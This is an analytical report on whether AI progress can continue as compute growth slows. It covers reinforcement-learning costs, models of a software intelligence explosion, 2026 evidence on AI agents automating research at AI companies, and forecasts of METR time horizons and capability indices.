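GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues constructed, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16. With their average value of k, an ordinary model would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to go from GPT-4.5's score to GPT-5's.

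OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but GPT-5 probably used less. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by enlarging pre-training. Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the cost of training, so it offered a cheaper way to improve a smaller model. A smaller model also costs less per token to run, which matters when it writes long chains of reasoning.

In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI's compute for reinforcement learning hadn't quite caught up with its compute for pre-training. If so, training GPT-5 took less than twice as much compute as its pre-training alone. And if that pre-training used less than half as much compute as all of GPT-4.5's training, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

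Developers can get this discount only once. An xAI chart suggested that by July 2025, Grok 4's reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as its pre-training. From that point, each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total cost of training several times.

Ord then estimated how much reinforcement learning compute would have to grow to replace pre-training as the source of progress. Other researchers' estimates suggest that using 1,000 times as much inference compute gives about the same benefit as the hundredfold increase in pre-training compute between early GPT models. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, its compute would have to grow a million-fold to give that benefit.

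Reinforcement learning is so inefficient because a model learns little from each attempt. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was correct. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

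The million-fold figure is a rough guess. It combines two estimates of the value of inference with slopes from a few OpenAI charts, mostly for competition mathematics. Later models fit the pattern, though. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to do equally well on tests of programming and science, as Ord would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. The slope could still be better for tasks where developers have put more work into designing good practice problems.

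### The bill for longer answers in 2026

Developers don't publish what they spend on reinforcement learning, so the 2026 data are more informative about the computing power needed to run models. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

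When capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it can supply the same number of users with answers 30 times as long after 2.2 years. If capacity had grown only as fast as computing power, this would have taken 3.6 years. Greater efficiency has therefore made long reasoning much easier to supply.

Some methods help more as texts get longer. Epoch AI measured how long users wait for the first token of an answer. The wait grew with the square of the text's length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If both patterns held exactly, a text ten times as long would make the wait 100 times as long for the GPT-5.6 versions, but only about ten times as long for the Claude models. Waiting time isn't the same as cost, and Epoch AI's result doesn't identify the cause of the difference, but the difference shows that systems already on sale can still have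 a lot of room for improvement.

### Nearly spent, or always replaced

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a leading advocate of scaling, said in November 2024 that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said researchers were "back in the age of wonder and discovery". TIME noted that his new company had less money and compute than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company depended on building more powerful models, said he had heard such arguments at every stage and expected scaling to continue.

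Several of the easy improvements have already been made. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between parameters and tokens, each of which can be discovered only once. Most of the early gains that reinforcement learning offered for little compute are gone too, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had scaled up to use the available compute.

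There is little sign of such a slowdown in methods so far. Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released about a year earlier. This figure, though a company's description of its own product, matches Tadepalli's average for previous years. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reports that methods were starting to contribute more than they had in 2022–2024, citing reinforcement learning, bolder changes to model designs and Muon, a new procedure for adjusting parameters.

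Progress also sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 points per year until April 2024 and by 0.69 points per year afterwards. The evidence that reasoning models caused this is weaker than it looks, because the change came several months before o1, and the test used to detect accelerations gave false alarms 38% of the time on artificial data.

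Better methods have therefore kept appearing, but they haven't made developers less dependent on compute. The transformer is worth much more to a company with a large budget, and reasoning models need far more computation for each answer. Even a method that is cheap to adopt can give developers a reason to buy more chips.

Large discoveries may also not come often enough to replace growth in compute. If that growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, methods would have to add an extra factor of two every year to keep effective compute growing at the old rate. That would take an additional improvement as large as reasoning, which was worth ten times the pre-training compute, about every 3.3 years. The transformer, the Chinchilla correction and reasoning models arrived in 2017, 2022 and 2024, which is about the right frequency. But the Chinchilla correction was worth less than fourfold,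 and developers made all three discoveries while their compute was growing rapidly. These discoveries also already count towards the threefold yearly gain, so the extra ones would have to come in addition to a similar series of discoveries.

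## Human researchers and AI research agents

Developers need more research to make large discoveries more often. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep advancing at a steady pace, and AI companies find it much harder to multiply researchers than chips.

### Hiring from a limited pool

Training a researcher takes years. If universities doubled their doctoral intake tomorrow, the extra researchers would start to graduate in about five years. The computing workforce has therefore grown slowly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that US programming jobs grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014 and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 6–7% a year.

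The leading AI companies have grown much faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that their total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the computing power of the world's AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Nobody has published growth rates for the compute that companies use for experiments, so the chip figure is a proxy. The staff figures are also rough, because they include salespeople and managers.

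Companies can't keep hiring at this rate, because most of their recruits come from a pool that grows slowly. If they employed 5% of the world's AI researchers and doubled their staff every year while the worldwide total grew 7% a year, they would employ every AI researcher in less than five years.

Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work. If two teams look for the same improvement, the second to find it adds little. For chips, Bloom and colleagues tried assuming that useful work grows with the number of researchers raised to the power of ¾. Ten times as many researchers would then do only 5.6 times as much useful work.

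### Copying a researcher

AI agents could remove the delay of training human researchers. Once a developer has trained one agent that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. At first, each copy might be much less productive than a human researcher. If an agent needs thousands of seconds of reasoning to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

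Forethought's model starts at the point where AI can do every part of AI research, and assumes that hardware stays fixed from then on. Better software lets the same chips run more agents, which improve the software further, but improvements also become harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps speeding up, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

The balance depends on a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. (Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, and efficiency here includes any new capability that is worth as much as running more agents.) In symbols:

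efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many agents are available to do that work, so:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work as the last. Twice as many agents need 35% longer to do it. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.8 times as much work, so they finish in 11% less time. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones go like this:

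| Doubling of efficiency | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| 3rd | 54 | 30 | 24 |
| 4th | 73 | 30 | 21 |
| 5th | 98 | 30 | 19 |
| 10th | 435 | 30 | 11 |
| All ten together | 1,605 | 300 | 188 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With r = 0.7 they take more than four years, and with r = 1.2 about six months. In the second case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 275 days. That can't happen, because r has to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

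Growth can slow and still be fast for a while. With r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under ten months. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to a year of current AI progress from hardware, spending and software combined.

### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing growth in human research effort with improvements in software. Forethought mostly uses estimates from Epoch AI:

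| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Forethought considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant to leading AI systems, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be above or below 1. The estimate also measures how efficiently researchers can train a system, while the number of agents depends on how efficiently a developer can run one.

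Forethought then raises its best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because the estimates leave out both improvements made after pre-training and most new capabilities. Each of these might increase r by up to a factor of two. It then lowers the range to 0.5–2, because past researchers had ever more compute for their experiments, while in the model that compute stops growing. Both adjustments are judgments, and they change the answer more than the data do. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and 29% less time if r is 2.

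A high r isn't unusual. Without duplicated work, r is the inverse of the exponent β in Bloom and colleagues' formula, so their value of 0.2 for chips corresponds to an r of 5. Chip progress never ran away because people did most of the research, and making chips denser didn't increase the number of people.

The reduction for fixed hardware may be too small, since discoveries like the transformer help less when compute isn't growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability eventually stops rising if compute stays fixed, however good the methods become. They also point out that researchers may have focused on methods for large models because they expected compute to grow. Researchers who expected it to stay fixed might look for different methods.

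Training time could also slow the loop, since each new generation of models takes months to train. Forethought argues that this would delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute.

### Researchers without enough experiments

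A more serious objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. With a fixed number of chips, a million extra agents might mostly wait for results.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. A company that minimises its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it won't change the ratio, because every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

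The same number determines how much extra researchers help when compute stays fixed. The formula for two inputs from the start of this report gives these results, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ and equal weights:

| σ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With no limit on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 270× | no ceiling |

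When σ is below 1, progress has a ceiling. The second row is the earlier example, with a cap of 32. But for the first tenfold increase in researchers, a σ of 0.83 gives nearly the same result as a σ of 1. A bottleneck with σ at 0.83 would therefore allow a substantial early speed-up but stop it later.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their research compute per employee between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to pay. The estimate is 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute.

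They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Each of these experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though chips became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

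If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in Forethought's model. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could also produce that acceleration. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. They cover only 27 company-years, the staff counts include non-researchers, and the wages come partly from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

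Critics of the bottleneck argument reply that past growth in compute is evidence against it. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown 100-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, while human research effort on leading systems has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had been in balance in 2012, the latest tenfold increase in compute would have sped up progress by less than 0.1%. No company would have paid for so small a gain, but AI companies all want more chips as well as more researchers.

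This is a strong argument that raw compute isn't the bottleneck, but a weaker argument that large experiments aren't. If the world's chips grow 3.3-fold a year and the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold, the world can run fewer experiments near the largest size each year. Companies would then have to buy much more compute to keep running the same number.

Researchers may be able to manage with smaller experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Agents could also check experiments for bugs before running them, stop them as soon as the answer is clear, or work on methods that need little training, such as better prompts. More efficient methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if developers use the same gains to make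 their largest models even larger.

### What agents did in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's R&D Automation Index grades work from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but nothing reached AL5. The company's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time.

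Anthropic based the index on its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from almost nothing is probably too large to be an artefact of the measurement, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

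In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint.

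Estimates of the speed-up from AI differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from Claude at about fourfold, but consider that figure very likely an overestimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the speed had doubled yet. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

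Ghaffary reports that OpenAI is also trying to automate its research and published an update on this in early September. In July, the company had said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model after pre-training, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

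Agents are strongest at work that people have already specified. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without that human direction. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

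The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small, handmade or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and they found many of the problems the authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They spent less than half of their model budget, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the results.

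Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The failures are less likely to be due to a weakness of one model, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same ones. Developers have since released stronger models.

The result is compatible with the companies' claims. Agents do well when a program can score each attempt, and they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. But nobody can automatically score judgments about whether a question is worth asking or when to abandon an approach. In Tadepalli's model, plentiful work on some research tasks can't fully make up for a shortage on others, so both the share of tasks that only people can do and the cost of running agents matter.

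### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues combine evidence of this kind into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. The condition is:

r × (increase in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better methods) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. From the relation between compute and index scores, they estimate that making methods 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

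The actual figure seems lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive since then, each point would correspond to a productivity gain of about 9%, or about 4% if they had become only twice as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

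The margin is smaller than it looks, because the threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, which equals the optimistic estimate of what AI contributes. But if many methods pay off only with more compute, improving them adds fewer points when compute is fixed, and the threshold rises. The newest models could also have a much stronger effect than the average over 16 points.

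Even a strong loop might run for only a short time. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and agents cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the other process. Agents might also become very good at improving code and mathematics, where programs can check the results, while improving more slowly at work that is harder to test.

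Agents make research effort easier to scale, because developers can run more of them without waiting for people to train as researchers. But they run on the same chips as experiments, model training and customers' requests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't pass 100%, so in the long run a company can add agents only as fast as its total compute grows and the compute each agent needs falls.

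## Forecasting capability when inputs slow down

The simplest way to forecast AI capability is to plot some measure of it against time and extend the line. Forecasters can also work from the inputs:

1. Project how fast each input will grow.
2. Subtract gains that developers can't repeat, such as a rise in one company's share of the world's chips.
3. Convert what remains into capability, using a relation that researchers have measured.

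A forecaster can extend a trend line without a theory of what causes progress, but has to assume that the causes will continue. AI systems improved while training compute grew about fourfold a year, so a forecast that extends their past results is conditional on that growth continuing. Working from the inputs makes this assumption explicit, but it also adds steps where a forecaster can go wrong. In 1980, a forecaster who asked when the known ways of shrinking transistors would run out would probably have predicted the end of Moore's law far too early, while one who simply extended the trend would have been right for decades.

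Many forecasts measure capability by METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

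### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They start by assuming that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. They also assume that better methods come from experiments, and that experiments need compute:

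yearly improvement in methods ∝ methods^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

As in Bloom and colleagues' formula, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by the level of methods gives their growth rate, which stays constant only if methods^β rises as fast as compute^λ. Methods therefore settle into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, this gives:

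growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so almost half of that slowdown would come from slower progress in methods.

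One test of whether γ is constant compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with Llama. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, with similar slopes in both families. The fitted γ was 0.454, which means that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. The test is weak because it covers only two families and relies partly on horizons inferred from other benchmarks. The line also flattens slightly for the largest models.

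The value of γ fits the older trend. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold and the horizon grows 12^0.454, or 3.1-fold. The horizon then doubles every 7.4 months, close to the seven months that METR observed.

The slope for Llama 3.1 doesn't fit the recent trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time for time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months as of April 2026. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year, which at this slope would take nearly hundredfold yearly growth in effective compute. Reasoning models may turn compute into longer horizons more efficiently than Llama 3.1 did, or part of the recent pace may come from a gain that developers can't repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, takes the second view and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026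 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

### Later milestones are delayed more

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, which *The Information* reported in 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to come after the slowdown starts. Allowing for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results lengthens the delays further, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

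The forecast's calendar dates now look wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At one doubling every four months, horizons would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027. The proportional relation between compute and horizons could still hold even if the starting point was wrong.

Whitfill and colleagues also exclude self-sustaining software progress from their model by assuming that extra researchers can't improve methods without more compute. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts apply only until such progress starts. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version has staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, and doesn't cover AI systems that do research and grow in number as they improve.

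### Two years from a 16-hour horizon

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every four months. Two years bring six doublings:

16 hours × 2⁶ = 1,024 hours

That is about six months of full-time work. Now suppose the growth rate of compute halves, from fourfold to twofold a year. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the doubling time becomes eight months, and two years bring only three doublings:

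16 hours × 2³ = 128 hours

That is a little over three weeks of work. The same calculation works for the other growth rates that came up earlier:

| Yearly growth in compute | When it would apply | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | Recent growth continues | 1,024 hours | 2 years |
| 2.5× | Leading companies can't increase their share of the world's chips | 250 hours | 3 years |
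| 2× | The growth rate halves | 128 hours | 4 years |
| 1.37× | Spending on chips grows only as fast as the economy | 41 hours | almost 9 years |

In practice, progress would slow some time after compute growth does. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use much larger training runs and researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the chips they have. Whitfill and colleagues' model does not include this delay between getting compute and releasing a better AI model.

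### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for most of 2026. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model completes nearly all of them, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond its data, and a few lucky results on the longest tasks can greatly change the estimate.

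Estimates of time horizons were already very uncertain at 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, going from the low end to the high end would take 14 months. The same model's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, so a forecast of "month-long tasks" means little unless it states the success rate.

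The doubling time of AI time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Changing the tasks had a bigger effect, as the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR (2026) switched to a larger set.

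Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

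METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that exponential progress continues on some tasks, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

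### Real research tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that extending METR's curve greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. He points out that the length of research tasks that agents inside OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extended curve implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his view of the level. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably around two or three hours. That is far below the 12 hours that METR measured for a model released in February.

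The same figures are less favorable to his argument about growth. Agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Doing better on tasks twice as long implies that the horizon at these lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. This is only rough evidence, because staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, but it suggests that performance on real work is improving, though it lags behind the benchmark by a large factor, and that high reliability is improving more slowly than occasional success.

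### The steady rise of the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on a single set of tasks, so it is less likely to run out of hard ones. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version.

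That is about what the inputs predict. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, 2.7 times as much effective compute adds 6.5 points. Twelvefold growth should then add:

6.5 × ln 12 / ln 2.7 ≈ 16 points a year

If compute growth slowed to twofold a year and progress in methods slowed in proportion, the index would rise about 8 points a year. If methods still improved threefold a year, it would rise about 12. Comparing the index's actual rise with these two rates would test Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute drives better methods.

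Evidence from Anthropic already gives some reason to doubt that assumption. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and published its findings on November 5. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

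If this is right, the rate of progress nearly doubled without a matching change in the growth of training compute, which couldn't happen if the two were strictly proportional. But this could be misleading for several reasons. Whitfill and colleagues' model also counts compute for experiments, which may have grown faster. METR redacted much of its analysis, and the staff's claim to be 12 times as productive comes from informal polls and interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one can still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

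### What each forecast depends on

In 2025, Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers were spending more. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, cheaper chips alone would increase computing power about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years. A commenter who started from chip production instead of budgets estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten this to 17 years.

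AI companies' revenue has since grown enough to make his condition less likely to apply in 2028. That growth doesn't remove the problem in 2030, when one system would cost $770 billion, more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on all capital projects in 2026.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because developers will no longer be able to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply. He thought they could still multiply its compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again within their existing budgets. He also warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising because developers spend more on inference, since the test takes little account of the cost of each answer.

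Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that progress would probably continue to 2030 if investment kept growing. It found little evidence for claims that AI was hitting a wall because scaling laws were failing or larger models were disappointing on benchmarks, but accepted that money, power and chips were getting harder to obtain. It forecasts by extending trends on benchmarks that already improve with compute, so it can't predict when AI will start to succeed at something new. It gave proving a substantial new theorem autonomously as an example of a task with little sign of progress. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof written in a language that computers can check. Claude didn't do this autonomously, but few forecasters working from compute would have predicted it for 2026.

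The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on research effort by AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of this speedup. They concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning a system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up.

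Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these don't assume any further acceleration from automation, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on that acceleration. But the biggest influence on the forecast was one partly redacted report about one company. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that a superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the probability somewhat below 50%.

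### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Predictions of a slowdown have often come too early. In late 2024, for example, some people claimed that language models had hit a wall. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but it later projected that Hyperion would be the world's largest site at the start of 2028.

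Extending a trend can also give a forecast that is too slow. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers predicted that the time horizon of models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, though this estimate is rough because the model solved so many of their tasks.

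Forecasts of very fast progress failed in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by that August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. The fastest curve in the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5's was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), and GPT-5.2 had reached only about 66 minutes by December.

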